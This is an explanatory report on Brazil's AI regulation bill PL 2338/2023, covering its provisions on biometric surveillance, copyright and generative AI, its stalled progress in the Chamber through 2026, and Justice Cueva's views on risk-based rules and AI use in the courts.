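Article 15 of the bill as introduced restricted live biometric identification, such as police cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a database. Police could use it only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it in connection with an individual prosecution. The case also had to involve a crime with a maximum sentence above two years, a search for victims or missing people, or a crime in progress. Congress had not passed such a law, so in practice the article would have been a moratorium.

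The campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("take my face out of your sights") wants police to stop using facial recognition altogether. In May 2024 it joined Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), the criminal-justice institute IBCCrim and other groups in writing to Gomes about his preliminary text. The main argument for a full ban is that the camera has to scan everybody who walks past, even when a judge has authorised a search for only one suspect. Mistakes can also lead to wrongful arrests, and critics in Brazil have long argued that these mainly affect Black people. Supporters of police use reply that officers need the technology to find fugitives and missing children, and that strict conditions can limit abuse.

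The Senate's text looks tougher than the jurists' and is probably more permissive. Article 13 now places live biometric identification in public among the forbidden uses, but with four exceptions:

- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation, where other evidence is unavailable and the offence is not minor;
- searches for victims and missing people, or serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety;
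- crimes in progress that carry more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge;
- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other court orders.

The exceptions no longer depend on a separate federal law, so police could rely on them as soon as the bill took effect. Only the first exception requires prior authorisation for the search itself. The fourth is the widest, because a city with many outstanding warrants could use it to justify running cameras all the time. An official must still review a match before police act on it, and use must be proportionate and strictly necessary.

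### Copyright

The jurists' copyright provision, Article 42 of the bill as introduced, allowed research organisations, journalists, museums, archives and libraries to copy works automatically for text and data mining, as long as they did not simply reproduce the works or unjustifiably harm the owners' economic interests. It did not require payment. The exception did not cover commercial developers, who were left to argue over how existing copyright law applied to them.

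Developers of generative AI then began using books, songs and news articles to build commercial products. In April 2024, Pro-Música Brasil (2024), the federal bar association and other groups asked the senators to add protection for artists, academics and journalists. They cited the European AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved the month before. The singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat spoke at a CTIA hearing in July, on a panel that also included Google. At the committee vote, Senator Randolfe Rodrigues read out a list of supporters that included Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres.

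Costa said creative work is an input, like iron in metalworking, and that those who use it should pay for it. Rogério wanted to take copyright out of the bill because he thought the subject was too complex for a general AI law. Gomes kept copyright in the bill but adjusted the wording, accepting parts of several amendments.

Under the Senate's text, developers must publish which protected works they used. Rights holders can refuse permission, and companies that use protected works to build commercial systems must pay for them. The payment should reflect, among other things, the company's size and the effect on competition. The Senate kept the research exception but narrowed it. According to DataGuidance, it covers research, journalism, archives, libraries, museums and educational bodies, provided the works are obtained lawfully and used for non-commercial purposes.

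The right to payment was the creators' clearest victory, but it may be the hardest part of the bill to enforce. Most large models are trained outside Brazil, on so many works that it is hard to tell what any one work contributed. The Senate set no tariff, so payment would depend largely on collective bargaining and the courts. Creators could also pursue a Brazilian start-up more easily than a foreign laboratory, although the rule on company size may partly offset this.

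### Generative and general-purpose AI

The bill as introduced had one provision on general-purpose systems, which required suppliers to include the system's indicated purposes in the preliminary assessment. That requirement suits a product with a few known uses much better than a chatbot that can draft a contract, discuss symptoms or write software. The bill's definition of AI covered only systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, until Gomes added "content" to the list.

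His text also defines three new terms. A general-purpose system is based on a model trained on large-scale data and can perform many different tasks, including some its developers did not plan for. Generative AI creates or significantly alters text, images, sound, video or code. Systemic risk is potential harm from such systems that would significantly affect individual and social fundamental rights.

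Developers of these systems must still make the preliminary assessment that became optional for others. If they find systemic risk, they must test for foreseeable dangers and document them before commercial release, and give firms that build on the system understandable technical documentation and instructions. Synthetic content must carry a marker of its origin.

The weak point is the Brazilian definition of systemic risk, which has no numerical threshold. The European AI Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a crude test but one that a company can apply. The Brazilian definition is also about rights, so it fits discrimination or surveillance better than a model that helps someone attack a power grid, though regulators could interpret it more broadly. Senator Nelsinho Trad had proposed rules for "interactive AI", a fast-growing use, but Gomes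 deferred them, saying the subject needed further study. Under a new clause, the SIA will periodically review whether the law needs updating.

### The Chamber of Deputies

A special committee of the Chamber took up the bill in May 2025, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, and held hearings that year. In December 2025 the federal government sent Congress a complementary bill on the SIA. Under the constitution, only the president may introduce bills on the organisation of the executive, so a court might have struck down a supervisory system that originated in a senator's bill.

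In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first. He had reason to, because the Senate could reject the deputies' changes and restore its own text. Ribeiro was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*.

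By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described a regulatory vacuum for companies, which still had to comply immediately with the electoral court's strict AI rules for the campaign.

The bill's latest documented status dates from 25 August 2026. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported that Ribeiro, in the middle of the election campaign, was still the rapporteur and urging Brazil not to miss its opportunity in the digital economy. Until the Chamber adopts its own text, the Senate's wording remains the latest adopted version of the provisions on biometrics, copyright and generative AI.

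In early December 2026, the Chamber passed a different technology bill, which does not replace PL 2338/2023. As Vilanova (2026) explained in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, the bill aims to increase competition and stop large platforms from favouring their own products. It has gone to the Senate.

The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill from the Senate carries over to the next legislature, but a special committee does not. If the deputies have not voted by then, the new Chamber would have to decide how to proceed with the bill and who should report on it.

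### Influence in Latin America

Brazil's bill is one of the most detailed in the region, but its influence on other countries is hard to establish. If another country's bill includes risk classes and impact assessments, its drafters could have taken them directly from the European AI Act, as the Brazilian jurists did from the proposal for it. An acknowledgment by the drafters, or wording that appears in the Brazilian text but not the European one, would be better evidence of borrowing from Brazil.

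## What Cueva has said about AI

Cueva explained his approach to AI regulation on 30 March 2022, when he took the chair at the commission's first meeting. Eight months later he described the finished draft as an average of opinions, so its clauses are a poor guide to his own views.

### His case for risk-based rules

Cueva began his address that day, which the Senado Federal published in full, with five principles that he thought were already widely shared: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. These are the OECD's AI principles of 2019. He also listed eight themes on which studies had found basic agreement, including privacy, non-discrimination and human control of technology. These match the headings of a survey of AI ethics documents that Harvard researchers published in 2020.

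He was more cautious about what a law should add to the principles, because he thought it risky to answer questions that nobody had yet formulated about a new technology. On its own, that concern supports a short, general law like PL 21/2020, but he also pointed out that some sectors were already using AI, and he found parts of the European Union's plans relevant. The EU wanted to define in advance certain activities risky enough to justify stricter regulation.

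Cueva seems to have reasoned that lawmakers can write strict rules for the uses of AI whose dangers they can already describe, and leave the rest to more general rules. That would explain why he took an interest in a detailed European law despite worrying about premature answers. He did not say outright that principles alone were inadequate.

The harms Cueva named all came from the European drafts: subliminal techniques that bypass consciousness, exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and some uses of biometric identification. The first two are rather unusual. Mendes, who spoke next, gave more everyday examples, such as a wrong medical diagnosis, a hiring system trained on biased records, and a person who loses their liberty because a facial recognition system misidentified them. Her examples make a stronger case for regulating AI in Brazil, because these harms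 can happen without anyone intending to manipulate people.

Cueva said nothing in the address about catastrophic risk or about people losing control of AI, beyond listing human control as a principle.

The commission later heard about the European approach from Eike Gräf of the European Commission, at the international seminar of June 2022. Cueva was on the agenda to open the seminar (Senado Federal, 2022). On the second day, Gräf joined a panel on risk-based regulation with Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum and Courtney Lang of ITI, a technology industry association (Senado Federal, 2022).

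### Objections to the risk-based approach

Virgílio Almeida's warning about path dependence is the objection closest to Cueva's own doubts. If nobody knows yet what the right questions are, a list of dangerous uses may commit the country to the wrong ones. To address this, the draft let the authority update the list, which helps with new uses but not if sorting systems by use turns out to be the wrong method. Still, Almeida does not seem to have concluded that Brazil should wait. In July 2025 he wrote an article with Bioni and Mendes, two members of the commission, that linked the case for a robust regulatory response to the dangers that AI would amplify Brazil's structural inequalities and deepen its dependence on foreign technology (Bioni, Mendes and Almeida 2025).

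Amendment No. 1, a rival proposal in the Senate, also relied on risk but measured it differently. It would have graded systems in a table by scenario, impact and probability, as civil aviation does, and a commission that included regulators and civil society would have revised the table periodically. In a Senado Federal transcript, a speaker argued that this would protect people from misuse without hindering AI. The method addresses a weakness in the approach Cueva described, because two systems with the same purpose can differ greatly in how often they fail and how much damage they do. But aviation regulators can estimate probabilities from decades of accident records. Most uses of AI have no comparable records, so many of the table's entries would be guesses. A list of uses is cruder, but firms can check it without making such estimates.

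Others objected to the timing. Senator Marcos Pontes, vice-chair of the CTIA, told Congresso em Foco in 2024 that it was silly to rush, because large companies already had compliance programmes and the delay would not put the population at risk. Cueva had treated the timing as settled because the Chamber had already passed Bismarck's bill and other bills were pending. Those bills show that legislators wanted a law, but legislators could have been wrong to want one then. A better reply to Pontes is that a compliance programme mostly enforces existing rules. If the law gives a refused borrower no right to an explanation, the programme does not create one, and it does nothing about companies that have no such programme.

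### Innovation

In his March 2022 address, Cueva did not discuss the fear that regulation would stop innovation. Mendes, however, argued there that suitable rules create the legal certainty that investment needs. Cueva came closest to the subject on 1 December 2022, when, according to the Senado Federal, he recalled the fear that the commission might do too little or too much.

Fernando Aith, a professor at the University of São Paulo, described the opposing view in *Regulação da IA para proteção de direitos fundamentais*. He wrote that critics of the European law keep repeating that it exaggerates the risks, will inhibit innovation and will leave Europe behind in the AI race. Critics in Brazil have also complained about legal uncertainty. An opinion article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) called it a paradox that a law meant to make the rules predictable could make them less predictable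 if the Chamber kept the text as it stood.

That is a good objection to Mendes's argument, because a law creates certainty only if firms can tell what it requires of them. The commission's draft made its requirements clearer with its list of uses than with words like "significant". The Senate's list is explicitly illustrative, which probably made the requirements less clear to firms.

### After the commission

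Cueva stayed involved in the debate after the jurists delivered their draft. The programme of a March 2023 conference (FGV Conhecimento, 2023) listed him as an opening speaker and moderator of the first panel. Two years later, a preliminary programme from the federal appeals court TRF2 (2025) included him in a seminar on AI in the courts, where judges were to present tools such as Galileu and Zeus. Cueva also co-edited *Inteligência artificial e desafios regulatórios* (2026), a book on the regulation of AI.

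None of this shows what he thinks of the Senate's changes to the draft. An editor may disagree with some chapters of a book, and a conference programme doesn't record the speakers' opinions. His position on generative AI is also unclear, because his 2022 remarks are about AI in general.

### The warning about overloaded courts

On 23 November 2026, Cueva told the news site bahia.ba that AI could overload the Brazilian justice system. Cedar News' *Ministro do STJ alerta que IA pode sobrecarregar a Justiça no Brasil* (2026) reported the warning but not his reasons.

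One plausible mechanism, whether or not he had it in mind, is that AI makes lawsuits easier to write. A lawyer who used to draft a few petitions a day can produce dozens, and people without a lawyer can produce their own. Some of these will cite precedents that do not exist, and somebody at the court has to look them up. Brazil's courts have little room for more work. In June 2026, Edson Fachin, who heads both the Supreme Court and the National Council of Justice, which oversees court administration, spoke of 75 million cases, according to Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026).

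Fachin drew a more hopeful conclusion than Cueva. He said that AI would help courts identify abuses of procedure without replacing judges. The two views are compatible, since AI can speed up both the filing and the handling of cases. Backlogs grow if filings increase faster than decisions. For example, a court that receives 100 cases a month and decides 100 has a stable backlog. If AI raises its decisions to 150 a month but new cases to 200, the backlog grows by 50 a month.

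Human review makes this harder because it limits how much time a judge can save. In *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026), Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, said he had moved to a civil court only because he was willing to use AI on its "absurd" volume of repetitive work. He built a new workflow with his staff and insisted that they always checked everything rather than delegating blindly. A court that works this way can go only as fast as people can check, whereas nobody has to check a petition before filing it, although a careful lawyer would.

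*IA no Judiciário* (Rangel, 2026) reports that Pedro Feu Rosa, an appeal judge, criticized the courts for adopting AI clumsily and missing a historic opportunity to simplify justice. If he is right, drafting documents faster leaves the underlying problem in place, while simpler procedures would reduce the work that each case creates.

### Logos and the rules for judges

Cueva's own court, the STJ, introduced a generative AI system called Logos in February 2025. It summarises cases in reports and drafts decisions for the justices. Bonin (2026) reported in *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial* on 15 November 2026, eight days before Cueva's warning, that the court would train its justices to use it.

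The National Council of Justice regulates such tools through Resolution 615/2025, which sets guidelines for developing, using and governing AI in the judiciary (TJSP, 2025). The resolution sorts systems by risk, much as the jurists' draft did. It forbids tools whose results people cannot review, and tools that assess someone's personality or behaviour to predict crime. Tools that help draft judicial texts count as low-risk if the judge supervises the work and settles the final version. Judges who use generative AI to help write a decision may choose whether to disclose this in the decision.

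It is unclear whether Cueva helped develop Logos or write the resolution. But the risk-based approach he discussed in 2022 now applies to his court, while the general law is still before Congress.

The resolution is probably more lenient towards drafting tools than the commission's draft would have been. The draft listed as high-risk any systems that help judges to investigate facts and apply the law, and a system that drafts decisions arguably helps them apply the law. The draft would also have required courts to tell people in advance about any AI system that affected them, whereas under the resolution a litigant may never learn that AI wrote the first version of a judgment.

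A fluent draft can steer a busy judge, who may check the citations and grammar but not ask whether the case should have come out the other way. This weakens the argument for lenient treatment, which is that the judge still decides. Ricardo Lewandowski, a former justice minister, raised a similar concern at the national bar conference in Salvador on the day of Cueva's warning. According to *Lewandowski alerta para riscos da inteligência artificial na advocacia e no Judiciário* in Bahia Notícias, he accepted that AI could speed up the courts but feared that it could make judging mechanical. He called algorithms "a kind of enigma" that carry the biases of the people who put them into practice.

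Cueva's 2022 principles also include explainability, non-discrimination and human control. But he offered them for AI in general and did not say in that address how a court should apply them. In a court, explainability could mean explaining how the model produced its draft, or only giving the written reasons that judges already owe the parties. Written reasons are much easier to provide, but if the model wrote them too, they may not show why the judge accepted them.
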